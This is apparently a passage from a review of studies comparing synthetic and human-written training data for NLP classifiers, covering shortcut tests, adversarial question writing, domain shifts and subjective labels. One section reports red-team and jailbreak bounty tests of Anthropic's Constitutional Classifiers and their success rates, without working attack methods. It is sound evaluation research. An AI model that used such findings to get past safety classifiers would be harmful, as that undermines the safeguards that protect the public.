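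Chance may also account for some of the differences between runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the classification layer. Accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8% on MultiNLI but ranged from 5% to 55% on the HANS items where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Zhang and Pavlick don't mention repeating their runs, and their models also began with a random classification layer. The advantage of human pairs across most settings is therefore more informative than any single result, including the one at 20,000.

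### Why the harm was small

The published counts of pairs with full lexical overlap help to explain the mild result:

| | Human pairs (MultiNLI) | Synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 391,722 | 1,819,813 |
| Pairs with full overlap | 2,380 (0.61%) | 26,554 (1.46%) |
| Entailment among these | 2,139 (89.9%) | 24,360 (91.7%) |

Full overlap is more than twice as common in the synthetic set, but it predicts entailment only slightly better there. The generator produced more examples that support the shortcut and more that contradict it.

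A random set of 73,080 synthetic pairs would contain about 940 entailed hypotheses with full overlap and about 90 that are not entailed. A human set of the same size would contain about 400 and 45. Full overlap therefore predicts entailment at nearly the same odds in both kinds of data, and it occurs in less than 2% of the pairs in each. The synthetic set does contain more examples that fit the shortcut, which might be why models trained on human pairs usually did better on HANS.

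The biased set is the opposite extreme, with 24,360 examples that support the shortcut and none that contradict it. Models trained on it did worst on almost every test, and their accuracy on examples where overlap gives the wrong answer fell towards zero. The experiment could therefore detect a harmful dataset, but the ordinary synthetic pairs were much less biased than this one.

### Other generators and harder tests

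Zhang and Pavlick tested only one family of shortcuts and one small generator. That generator had learned the task from MultiNLI, so it is not surprising that it closely reproduced MultiNLI's link between overlap and entailment. The generators that Proebsting and Poliak used were given only instructions, and their text contained much stronger give-aways than the crowd workers' text did. Zhang and Pavlick report no hypothesis-only test, so their synthetic pairs may contain give-away words that HANS would not reveal.

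A generator fine-tuned on human data still produces shortcuts. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on SNLI and then filtered its output, removing pairs with features that had high z-statistics, such as certain words, sentence length, lexical overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only classifier. The filter removed about 85% of the generated pairs. The researchers then trained the generator to avoid such features and filtered its new output. Models trained on the resulting datasets, all of which also included human pairs, scored up to 13.3 points higher on tests of shortcuts like those in HANS than models trained on the original human data.

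People can also revise generated pairs. In *WANLI* (2022), GPT-3 generated the pairs, and people labelled them and revised some of the text. A model trained on about 103,000 of these pairs scored 89.4% on HANS, where always answering "entailment" would give 50%. A model trained on synthetic text can therefore score well on this test, at least when people have checked the text.

The closest evidence on newer generators comes from Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*. They fine-tuned several commercial models on 10,000 human SNLI pairs, then repeated this with up to 500 pairs per label replaced by synthetic ones. They did not use HANS, but they had six difficult test sets, including three rounds of a collection called ANLI. Average accuracies on these were:

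| Trained model | Human pairs only | With simple synthetic pairs | With complex synthetic pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.6% | 58.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65.9% | 64.4% | 68.7% |
| Command R | 59.5% | 56.5% | 58.2% |

For the complex pairs, the generator wrote four-sentence premises and hypotheses that depended on several parts of them. The researchers rated the difficulty of samples from 1 to 10, and the averages were 3.4 for simple synthetic pairs, 3.8 for human pairs and 4.5 for complex synthetic pairs. The simple pairs may have lowered scores because they were too easy, not because they contained more shortcuts. Command R lost accuracy when trained on either simple or complex pairs written by GPT-4o-mini, so a set that helps one model may not help another.

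Other synthetic inference sets, such as the 685,000 pairs in *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models* (2024), are meant to cover many domains. No one seems to have published a comparison of human-written pairs and unfiltered pairs from a more recent generator, either on HANS or in a crossed hypothesis-only test.

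## People trying to fool the trained model

A person trying to fool a model can look at its mistakes and try something new, whereas a challenge set is fixed and an attack program follows one method. Training on synthetic as well as human-written questions can make a question-answering model about twice as hard for people to fool. In the experiment that found this, however, the model that generated the synthetic questions had first been trained on questions that people wrote to fool earlier models.

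### Writing questions until the model fails

Crowd workers usually write training examples without seeing how a model would respond. In adversarial data collection, a worker writes a question, sees the model's answer immediately and keeps trying until the model gets one wrong. Someone then removes the questions with no clear correct answer. The rest can be used to test or train models, and a model trained on them can become the target of the next round.

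AdversarialQA is a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a stretch of text from the passage. Workers wrote the questions to fool three increasingly strong models, BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa. The collection has one part for each model and 30,000 training questions in total. The passages come from SQuAD, whose training set contains about 88,000 questions that people wrote without trying to fool a model.

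The drawback is cost, because most attempts to fool a good model fail. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, by Bartolo and colleagues (2021), includes a test in which paid workers wrote questions to fool models. Against a model trained on SQuAD and AdversarialQA, workers took 96 seconds per question and 15.5% of their questions produced a confirmed error, or about 10 minutes of work per error. Against a more robust model, they took 113 seconds per question and succeeded 6.7% of the time, or about 28 minutes per error. Workers earned 20 cents per question plus 50 cents for each confirmed error, so a successful question cost about $1.80 against the weaker model and $3.50 against the more robust one, not counting the expert who checked it. Each improvement in the model makes the next round of human data more expensive, so a generator that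 could write such questions would be valuable.

### The four steps of the generator

Bartolo and colleagues produced their synthetic questions in four steps:

1. Choose a passage from Wikipedia.
2. Choose a stretch of the passage to be the answer.
3. Have a language model called BART write a question that fits the passage and the answer.
4. Have six question-answering models try the question, then keep it, change its answer or discard it.

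For the second step, they trained a model to score every stretch of the passage as a possible answer. The score for the stretch that starts at word $i$ and ends at word $j$ is

$$p_{ij}=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{d}s_{ik}\,e_{kj}}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where the $d$ numbers $s_{ik}$ describe word $i$ as a starting point, the numbers $e_{kj}$ describe word $j$ as an end point, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. Because each stretch gets its own score, the chosen answers can overlap, as about 30% of the human ones do.

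The choice of answers made a clear difference. On the questions that had fooled RoBERTa, a model trained on questions about names, dates and similar items had an F1 score of 24.0, while one trained on questions about answers chosen by the new method scored 32.8. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and measures the overlap in words between a model's answer and the correct one. The new method also produced more than twice as many questions, but the results were similar when the comparison used samples of 87,000 from each method.

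In the third step, the kind of question BART generates depends on the questions it was trained on. For example, one passage is about the actors who played the Master in the television series *Doctor Who*, and the chosen answer is "Derek Jacobi". After training on ordinary SQuAD questions, BART generated a question about who portrayed the Master in a particular 2007 episode, which the passage states almost directly. After training on AdversarialQA, it generated "Who played the Master first, Derek Jacobi or John Simm?" Answering that requires comparing two parts of the passage.

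Harder generated questions are more often invalid. The researchers read 30 questions from each version of BART. When BART was trained on ordinary questions, 90% of its questions were valid, compared with 70% to 77% when it was trained only on adversarial ones. The invalid questions were usually well formed but did not match their intended answers. Training on both kinds gave 93%, though 30 questions are too few to distinguish this from 90%.

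The fourth step is meant to repair these mismatches. If at least five of the six models give the intended answer, the question is kept unchanged. If fewer do but at least two agree with each other, their answer replaces the intended one. Otherwise the question is discarded. A stricter rule that kept only questions all six models answered as intended worked less well, presumably because it removed valid questions that were hard.

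### Synthetic questions in place of human ones

These are the F1 scores of RoBERTa models trained on different questions and tested on human ones:

| Training questions | Number | SQuAD | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary | 87,599 | 86.3 | 64.3 | 43.5 | 26.7 |
| Human, ordinary and adversarial | 117,599 | 86.9 | 72.2 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| Synthetic, BART trained on ordinary | 87,598 | 82.6 | 52.1 | 32.3 | 22.3 |
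| Synthetic, BART trained on adversarial | 87,598 | 80.1 | 53.0 | 40.9 | 33.3 |
| Synthetic, BART trained on both | 87,598 | 84.7 | 58.8 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Synthetic, relabelled and filtered | 380,785 | 87.0 | 70.0 | 58.7 | 45.9 |

Without relabelling, synthetic questions were a poor substitute for human adversarial ones. On the questions that had fooled BERT, a model trained on the best synthetic set of about 88,000 questions scored 44.1, compared with 65.3 for a model trained on human questions that included adversarial ones. On ordinary SQuAD questions, the same two models were only 2.2 points apart, so an ordinary test would not have shown most of the difference.

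Synthetic questions beat ordinary human questions on the two hardest sets, but the gains came from two different versions of BART. The version trained on both kinds of question led by 0.6 points on the BERT set, which is well within the variation between training runs. The version trained only on adversarial questions led by 6.6 points on the RoBERTa set but was behind ordinary human data on the other three sets.

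Much of this is due to BART's own training. When BART had been trained only on ordinary questions, its output was worse training data than ordinary human data on all four tests. It had to be trained on human adversarial questions before it could write useful ones. Some of the benefit might come from quantity, since the adversarial training set had 30,000 questions and the ordinary one had 10,000. But a version trained only on the questions that had fooled BERT, about a third of the adversarial ones, still led to a score of 40.6 on the BERT set, compared with 32.3 for the version trained on ordinary questions.

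Relabelling closed most of the remaining gap. On the BERT set, a model trained on roughly 567,000 raw synthetic questions scored 45.4. Training on about 529,000 of them after relabelling raised the score to 57.6, and a further filter on the choice of answers raised it to 58.7, within 6.6 points of the model trained on human adversarial data. Most of the improvement therefore came from better answers rather than more questions.

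Bartolo and colleagues describe this model as trained solely on synthetic data, which is true of its training questions. But the generator was trained on 30,000 human adversarial questions, and the six models that corrected its answers were presumably trained on human data too. A developer with no adversarial human data could not use the same method.

### Synthetic questions added to human ones

For the main experiment, the researchers first trained a model on synthetic questions and then on SQuAD and AdversarialQA. They also let crowd workers try to fool it and measured the validated model error rate, averaged over the workers. The results, with F1 averaged over six training runs, were:

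| Training questions | Fooled BiDAF | Fooled BERT | Fooled RoBERTa | Error rate against new human questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.2 | 43.3 | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| SQuAD and AdversarialQA | 73.9 | 64.8 | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| The same plus 314,811 synthetic | 76.0 | 68.3 | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| The same plus about 1.8 million synthetic | 76.2 | 68.9 | 57.8 | 12.3% |

The halved error rate is relative to a model already trained on all the human adversarial questions, which makes the result more impressive than if the baseline had been trained on SQuAD alone. However, the two headline gains seem to come from different models. The reported 3.7-point rise in F1 matches the average gain of the model trained with 1.8 million synthetic questions, while the 8.8% error rate comes from the one trained with 314,811.

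For each model, 30 to 40 people wrote a total of 705 to 820 questions. If all the questions were independent, the drop in the pooled error rate from 15.5% to 6.7% would be more than five standard errors. Questions from the same person tend to be alike, so the real uncertainty is larger, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the drop. Chance could easily explain why the model trained on more synthetic questions did worse against people, since the pooled rates of 6.7% and 9.2% differ by less than two standard errors even if the questions are treated as independent.

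Training on AdversarialQA reduced the human error rate by only three points, although it raised F1 on the BERT set by more than 20. Adding the synthetic questions raised F1 only slightly but greatly reduced the error rate. One possible reason is that AdversarialQA contains only questions that fooled some earlier model, whereas workers in the new test could submit any question they liked. A model might improve on many moderately hard questions without getting much better at the hardest ones.

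More human data of the same kind would probably not have produced the gains that the synthetic questions did. The benefit of adding AdversarialQA questions levels off after about 5,000 or 6,000, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added just 0.5 points of F1. The synthetic questions may have helped by applying the tricks in the human questions to many new answers, by passing on the combined judgement of six models, or by adding a stage of training that the baseline did not have. The experiment does not separate these causes. A different pre-trained model, ELECTRA, showed similar gains in F1 from the same synthetic questions.

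### Imitated attacks and swapped words

A program can also make adversarial training data cheaply by swapping words in existing examples. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with imitating human attacks. Its main test was ANLI, the set of difficult inference pairs that Stacey and colleagues also used. Crowd workers wrote ANLI's hypotheses over three rounds, first to fool a BERT model and then stronger RoBERTa models.

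The researchers started with a BERT classifier trained on ordinary inference data and about 16,900 human attacks from round 1. They then trained it further on synthetic examples generated by the language model T5 and tested it on all three rounds. Neither model had been trained on rounds 2 or 3. T5 was about as good at inference as BERT, so the classifier could not improve simply by copying a much better model.

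The imitation took two forms. In direct imitation, T5 learned from the human attacks to write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. In guided imitation, a small classifier also steered T5's choice of each word towards the intended label. Guided imitation tended to recombine phrases from existing attacks. For instance, it took a statement about one place's growing population and applied it to a ski resort from another example.

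The classifier's accuracy, averaged over three runs, was as follows:

| Synthetic examples added | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
| TextFooler word swaps | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% |
| BERT-Attack word swaps | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% |
| Direct imitations of ordinary pairs | 22.9% | 28.1% | 29.4% |
| Guided imitations of ordinary pairs | 33.9% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
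| Direct imitations of human attacks | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% |
| Guided imitations of human attacks | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% |

Imitations of human attacks improved accuracy by up to 11 points on the later rounds. Word swaps reduced accuracy on rounds 1 and 2 and raised it only slightly on round 3. Imitations of ordinary inference pairs helped little or not at all, even though the same generator produced them with the same methods. As with BART, the generator had to be trained on human attacks before its output helped.

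The improved scores are still low. The classifier's accuracy rose from slightly worse than random guessing among three labels to about 40%. Accuracy can fall below chance here because workers had selected pairs that misled similar models.

It is not clear why imitation works. Sinha and colleagues checked 100 generated examples from each method and found correct labels on 78% of the guided imitations, 51% of the TextFooler examples and 39% of the direct imitations. Direct imitation still beat word swaps easily, though its labels were barely better than random. Stronger attacks did not make better training examples either. Among correctly labelled examples, TextFooler's fooled the classifiers at least 94% of the time and the imitations 76% to 88%. The researchers found these results surprising and offer no firm explanation.

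They also varied the number of human attacks that the generator learned from. With about 1,000, direct imitation raised accuracy to 36.5% on round 2 and 36.1% on round 3, but with 100 it was no better than adding nothing. The classifier had still trained on all 16,900 human attacks, so this result doesn't show that 1,000 are enough to build a robust classifier.

The results are much weaker on a second task, hate speech detection, where imitation clearly helped only against the round of attacks that the generator had imitated. The measure was AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random hateful text as more hateful than a random harmless one. Direct imitation raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.84 on the imitated round. On the two later rounds, guided imitation raised it by 0.02, which is about one standard error, and direct imitation slightly lowered it. Word swaps changed AUC by at most 0.02 on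 any round.

Sinha and colleagues did not ask people to attack the new classifiers. The classifier had not seen the examples from rounds 2 and 3, but people had written them to fool other models. Someone who could see the improved classifier's answers might find different weaknesses. The crowd-worker test by Bartolo and colleagues is therefore stronger evidence about human adversaries, although it covers only question answering. Sinha and colleagues also found that training on imitations reduced accuracy on ordinary inference pairs.

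### Safety classifiers trained on synthetic data

More recently, developers have used synthetic data to train classifiers that guard chat models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a system at the AI company Anthropic that checks requests to its Claude models and the models' replies, and blocks those that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The system is designed to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that get a model to answer nearly every forbidden question in some field.

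The training data starts from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. On chemical weapons, for example, it permits content about school chemistry and forbids content about buying restricted chemicals. A language model not trained to refuse requests writes questions for every category, with both harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate these texts, paraphrase them or rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks, and a model also generates new attacks. The researchers add harmless examples to teach the classifiers not to block too much. When a new danger appears, they can change the list and generate new data without waiting for people to write it.

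To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated total of 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). They submitted 113 reports, but none described an attack that got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Any classifier can resist more attacks by blocking more, so this test is weak evidence of how well a usable system would resist them.

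Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the work, reports that an improved version of the classifiers refused only 0.38 percentage points more of the ordinary conversations than the model did on its own, an increase that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak attempts, the success rate fell from 86% without the classifiers to 4.4% with them. The classifiers also did better than larger models that were given instructions for the task but no special training. However, programs generated these attacks, and some used the same kinds of rewriting as the training data. The researchers report similar protection on a separate set of attacks that used other methods.

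Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got answers to all eight questions, all in the last two days, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Participants could check their results with an automatic grader, which made the task easier than a real attack.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a successor, also trained largely on synthetic data. It judges each reply together with the request that led to it, and uses a cheap first check to decide which exchanges need a closer look. They counted a high-risk finding whenever one attack got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions:

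| System | Attempts | High-risk findings | Refusals of ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Request and reply judged together | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| The same in two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation required and refuses 87% less often than the original classifiers. That is a drop to 0.05% from the 2025 figure of 0.38%. The drop from the earlier design in the table, which refused 0.073%, is about a third.

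A single finding is also too few to give a reliable rate. If the final system were as vulnerable as the earlier design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 findings on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The results also depend on who does the testing. Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak in the two-stage version, but outside experts did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

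We can't tell from these tests whether synthetic training data is better or worse than human data for this purpose. They mainly compare the trained system with an unguarded model, classifiers that were instructed but not trained, and earlier versions of the same system, not with a classifier trained on human-written attacks. The training data also isn't purely synthetic. Contractors supplied harmless examples for the first system, and Cunningham and colleagues imply that some attacks by human testers were used to train the later one. To compare the two kinds of data directly, researchers would train one classifier on human-written attacks and another on the same number of synthetic ones, set both to refuse the same small share of ordinary traffic, and assign testers to them at random.

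## Inputs from unfamiliar domains

In a domain test, researchers train a model on one kind of text, such as photo captions, and measure its average accuracy on another, such as legal documents. People wrote the test inputs for other purposes, whereas an attack uses inputs chosen to mislead the model and measures how badly it can do.

Domain tests don't alter any text, so an edit can't invalidate the label. But two datasets may define the same label differently. If one dataset counts crude insults as hate speech and another doesn't, a model that learned the first definition will be marked wrong for applying it to the second, however well it processes the text.

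Human-written text is already an unfamiliar domain for a model trained on synthetic text. In *Synthetic vs. Gold*, Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025) trained cyberbullying classifiers on messages written by language models. The classifiers often labeled more than 90% of held-out synthetic messages correctly, but averaged at most about 76% on human-written ones.

Comparisons between a model trained on a human dataset and one trained on generated text are often uneven. Researchers usually test both on a held-out part of the human dataset, which favors the model trained on the rest of it. Testing on a second human dataset that is unfamiliar to both models removes this advantage.

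### Testing on a second human dataset

Lee, Pujara and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Data Creators*, ran both kinds of test on question answering. They gave the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo one example from a human dataset and asked for five more in the same format with different content. They based the next requests on the new examples, and continued until the synthetic set was as large as the human one.

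The researchers tried four ways of choosing the next example from five: picking one at random, picking the one least like the last example, picking the one most like it, or using all five in turn. The last method, which they call Tree, keeps the data closer to the original example because it takes fewer steps to produce a dataset of the same size. Each Tree dataset cost at most $4.20 to generate.

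They then trained RoBERTa-large on human or synthetic questions. These are some of the accuracies, with the Tree method for the synthetic data:

| Dataset used or imitated | Same dataset, human data | Same dataset, synthetic data | Second dataset | Second dataset, human data | Second dataset, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 81.0% | 68.4% | WinoGrande | 52.1% | 50.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 68.2% | 48.5% | RiddleSense | 41.5% | 40.1% |
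| RiddleSense | 56.5% | 42.3% | CommonsenseQA | 40.9% | 43.4% |
| BoolQ | 85.6% | 69.7% | PubMedQA | 62.8% | 64.6% |
| CREAK | 81.2% | 72.7% | StrategyQA | 48.7% | 54.8% |

Training on human-written questions gave much higher scores than training on generated ones when the test questions came from the same human-written dataset, but most of the lead disappeared on the second dataset. For CommonsenseQA, the lead shrank from almost 20 points to 1.4. Much of what the model learned from the human-written questions was apparently specific to that dataset.

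In eight of the ten dataset pairs, models trained on Tree data scored higher on the second dataset than models trained on human data. Some of these wins are weak evidence for Tree data. With StrategyQA for training and CREAK for testing, the model trained on human data and three of the four trained on synthetic data all scored exactly 49.27%, probably because each gave the same answer to every question. The model trained on human data had also scored only 49.6% on StrategyQA itself, so it had learned nothing that could carry over to CREAK. In another pair, the human training set had just 160 examples.

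The two biomedical datasets, BioASQ and PubMedQA, provide better evidence. Models trained on one and tested on the other scored 81.4% with synthetic training data and 67.1% with human data. In the reverse direction, the scores were 66.0% and 56.2%. The paper's headline gain of "up to 17.5%" is the first difference, 14.3 points, divided by the synthetic score.

The generation method also mattered a great deal. With examples chosen at random, synthetic data did better in only three of the ten pairs. Lee and colleagues calculate their headline gains from the best of the four versions in each case, which makes synthetic data look better. But Tree was also best, or tied for best, on every original dataset, so a developer could have picked it without looking at the second dataset in each pair.

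### Choosing the domains in advance

Lee and colleagues let the generator drift from its starting example. A developer can instead decide beforehand which kinds of text the data should cover. *A synthetic data approach for domain generalization of NLI models*, by Hosseini and colleagues, describes how they did this for the 685,000 synthetic inference pairs mentioned earlier.

They first prompted a version of Google's PaLM 2 with 18 texts from eight domains, such as news and product reviews, and had it propose new domains with sample texts. The model kept proposing certain domains, especially internet forums, so they picked 38 domains by hand, including recipes, legal documents, song lyrics and phone conversations, and generated similar numbers of premises for each. Half were short, averaging 21 words, and half were paragraphs averaging 60.

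A second model, FLAN-PaLM with 540 billion parameters, then wrote a hypothesis and a label for each premise. It had learned the task from MultiNLI, whose labels are evenly balanced, and its own labels were 35% entailment, 31% contradiction and 34% neutral. Three of the researchers labelled 500 of the pairs. The synthetic labels matched the majority label for 80% of the pairs that had one, and for 90% of the pairs on which all three researchers agreed.

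The main test was TRUE, a collection of 11 datasets for judging whether a text is consistent with its source. It includes summaries, dialogue, factual claims and paraphrases, and none of the trained models had seen any of these datasets in fine-tuning. The measure was again AUC, here as a percentage, so guessing gives 50. These are the averages for three sizes of T5:

| Training data | 60 million parameters | 770 million | 11 billion |
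|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 63.5 | 77.8 | 82.8 |
| ANLI | 51.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| WANLI | 65.2 | 79.7 | 83.7 |
| All three combined | 65.3 | 82.2 | 85.7 |
| Synthetic, 38 domains | 72.1 | 84.7 | 85.8 |

Training on synthetic data beat training on MultiNLI by almost nine points with the smallest model and three with the largest. A synthetic sample the size of MultiNLI did about as well as the full synthetic set, so the quantity of data doesn't explain the gain.

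Broad coverage can outweigh poorer examples. Suppose a human dataset covers five of 20 domains, and a model trained on it is right 90% of the time in those five and 70% elsewhere. A synthetic dataset covers all 20, but its examples are less realistic, and a model trained on it is right 80% of the time in every domain. The model trained on human data scores higher on the human dataset's own test, by 90% to 80%, but the model trained on synthetic data scores higher over all 20 domains, by 80% to 75%. The real results follow the same pattern. On each inference dataset's own test, the best single training set was usually the one from that dataset. For example, the largest model scored 73.4% on ANLI when trained on ANLI's training data and 57.9% when trained on the synthetic data.

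MultiNLI's training premises come from only five genres. Many of the TRUE test sets consist of news summaries, dialogue or claims about Wikipedia articles, and the 38 synthetic domains include news, casual dialogue and Wikipedia. So the model trained on synthetic data did well partly because the test domains were more familiar to it. That is a legitimate benefit of choosing which domains to cover, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on domains the developer didn't think of.

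The size of the generator may matter as much as the range of domains. FLAN-PaLM is about 50 times larger than the largest T5 model and had already been trained on language inference. Some of its skill presumably passed to the smaller models through the labels, and this would have happened with fewer domains too.

### Synthetic data tied to its source documents

A synthetic dataset can also be narrower than the human alternative. *TrueTeacher* (Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of making training data for one of the tasks in TRUE, deciding whether a summary is consistent with its article. Each method supplied 100,000 examples based on articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. The researchers tested the trained models on summaries of those articles and on XSum, another news collection.

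Four of the methods mostly start from existing text and damage it. FactCC, for example, takes sentences from the article and negates them or swaps names and numbers. Falsesum removes phrases from a human summary and has a model fill the gaps with other material. The fifth method, TrueTeacher, has five T5 models of different sizes summarise each article, and FLAN-PaLM judges whether the results are consistent. The baseline was ANLI, the human-written inference data. With the 11-billion-parameter T5, the AUC scores were:

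| Training data | CNN and *Daily Mail* | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (human) | 81.1 | 85.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 66.2 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 65.1 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 69.7 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 85.7 |

Falsesum looked like the best choice on the first collection, but it fell more than 15 points below human data on the second. Both collections are news, so even a modest change of source exposed the problem.

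Gekhman and colleagues also looked for the cause by fixing Falsesum's wrong labels and unrealistic summaries separately. A model trained on Falsesum's data and ANLI scored 80.8 across all of TRUE's summary tests. The score rose to 85.3 when FLAN-PaLM relabelled the Falsesum examples, and to 85.5 when the researchers instead used TrueTeacher's summaries but flipped enough labels to match Falsesum's error rate. Wrong labels and unrealistic summaries therefore lowered the score by about the same amount.

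However, TrueTeacher had an advantage on the XSum tests. Its five T5 models were trained to summarise on XSum, so the summaries they wrote for its training data probably resembled those in the tests, although the articles came from elsewhere. The methods that did badly are also a poor guide to current practice, because they use rules or small gap-filling models rather than a large language model that writes whole texts.

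### Tasks on which people disagree

In *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) examined how synthetic training data performs when the label is a matter of judgement. They asked 54 crowd workers which task in a pair was more objective, and used the answers to rank ten tasks by objectivity. For each task, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 3,000 texts per label, either from instructions alone or with a few real texts to imitate. The researchers trained classifiers on human and synthetic datasets of the same size and tested them all on human text.

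These are results for BERT, from more objective tasks to more subjective ones. The measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label:

| Task | Human data | Synthetic, instructions only | Synthetic, with real examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topic | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Emotion in Reddit comments | 93.7 | 72.7 | 81.9 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
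| Sarcasm in headlines | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Training on synthetic data instead of real data lowered scores by three to six points on the four most objective tasks and by up to 41 points on the others. Including real examples in the prompt usually recovered part of the loss. For irony, synthetic data then outperformed real data, which the researchers tentatively attribute to the generator's skill at creative writing.

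Individual texts followed a similar pattern. On eight of the ten tasks, models trained on instruction-only data were more accurate on texts whose label most annotators agreed on. Models trained on human data showed the same effect, but it was usually weaker.

Li and colleagues suggest that the generator doesn't capture the full range of human humour or sarcasm. Their measurements support this, since the synthetic texts were less varied than the human ones, especially on subjective tasks. But classifiers trained on human texts probably also benefited from being tested on texts from the same collection. When crowd workers labelled a sample of the humour texts, they agreed barely more often than chance. A classifier that scores 97 on those texts can't be relying on a shared sense of what is funny. It has probably learned how jokes and other texts in that collection differ in style, which the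 generator's instructions don't describe. The sarcasm data has the same weakness, because its headlines come from a few selected sources that a model might learn to recognise.

These scores are from a 2023 generator, and newer ones may do better. The cyberbullying study used GPT-4o, Llama 3 (mostly version 3.3) and Grok 2, and still found a substantial gap. Its human data came from WhatsApp role-plays in which pre-teens acted as bullies, victims and supporters. There were 1,314 messages for training and 439 each for validation and testing. Kazemi and colleagues trained BERT on the human messages with human labels, on the same messages with labels from a language model, and on wholly synthetic conversations, repeating each set-up at least 45 times:

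| Training data | Labels or text from | Accuracy on human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages, human labels | – | 81.5% |
| Human messages, synthetic labels | Llama | 79.1% |
| Human messages, synthetic labels | GPT-4o | 77.9% |
| Human messages, synthetic labels | Grok | 75.2% |
| Synthetic messages, same number | Llama | 73.4% |
| Synthetic messages, twice as many | Llama | 75.8% |
| Synthetic messages, same number | GPT-4o | 70.2% |
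| Synthetic messages, same number | Grok | 52.2% |

The paper describes the 75.8% accuracy from training on the larger Llama set as close to the 81.5% from training on human data. However, only 30.3% of the test messages are harmful, so a classifier that called everything harmless would score 69.7%. Human data improved on that score by 11.8 points and the larger Llama set by 6.1, about half as much. GPT-4o's messages gave almost no improvement. Human messages labelled by Llama gave about 80% of the improvement that human labels did, which suggests that replacing the text lowered accuracy more than replacing the labels.

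The comparison favours human data because the human training messages came from the same role-plays as the test. But the synthetic data also had an advantage, because the researchers gave the generators the same four situations that the pupils had acted out, such as a shy boy inviting his class to a ballet performance. A developer who didn't know the test conversations would probably have generated less relevant data.

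### Hate speech and functional tests

Hate speech detection also depends on judgement, but researchers have several human datasets from different websites to test on. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used eight generators to build a synthetic training set of 67,452 examples. It has nearly equal numbers of examples for each of 34 groups of people, and half the examples for each group are hateful. They chose the labels by a vote among six models.

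The closest comparison with human data is between two RoBERTa classifiers, one trained on this synthetic set and the other, LFTW-RoBERTa, trained on texts that people wrote over four rounds to fool earlier classifiers. The classifier trained on synthetic data had a higher F1 score on a machine-written test set (87.1 against 79.4) but a lower one on average across three human-written test sets (70.4 against 73.8).

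The human-data classifier showed a similar split after further training on the synthetic set. Its average over all four tests rose from 75.2 to 77.3, which Zhang and colleagues present as a sign that the synthetic data complements the human data. But its average over the three human-written sets stayed at 73.8, so the whole gain came from the machine-written one. Another classifier, Detoxify-BERT, improved by two points on human text. The researchers had also used one of the human-written sets, HateXplain, to decide how many votes a text needed to be labeled hateful, so that test was not fully independent of the synthetic data.

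Synthetic data looks more useful when a subject is too recent to appear in existing training sets. The researchers generated 540 examples on six newer topics, including face masks, vaccines and the attack on the US Capitol. Training on these raised LFTW-RoBERTa's F1 on a test set about the same topics from 63.2 to 69.9, and Llama 3.1 8B's from 61.0 to 76.7. The researchers did not try training on 540 human-written examples, which might have worked as well or better but would have taken longer to collect.

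HateCheck, a functional test set, sorts its cases by type because an average score does not show which kinds of text a classifier gets wrong. According to *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025), it has 3,728 cases, of which 2,563 are hateful. The other 1,165 include slurs that a group has reclaimed, denials of hateful statements, and replies that object to hate. A classifier that labeled everything hateful would be right 69% of the time but get every harmless case wrong.

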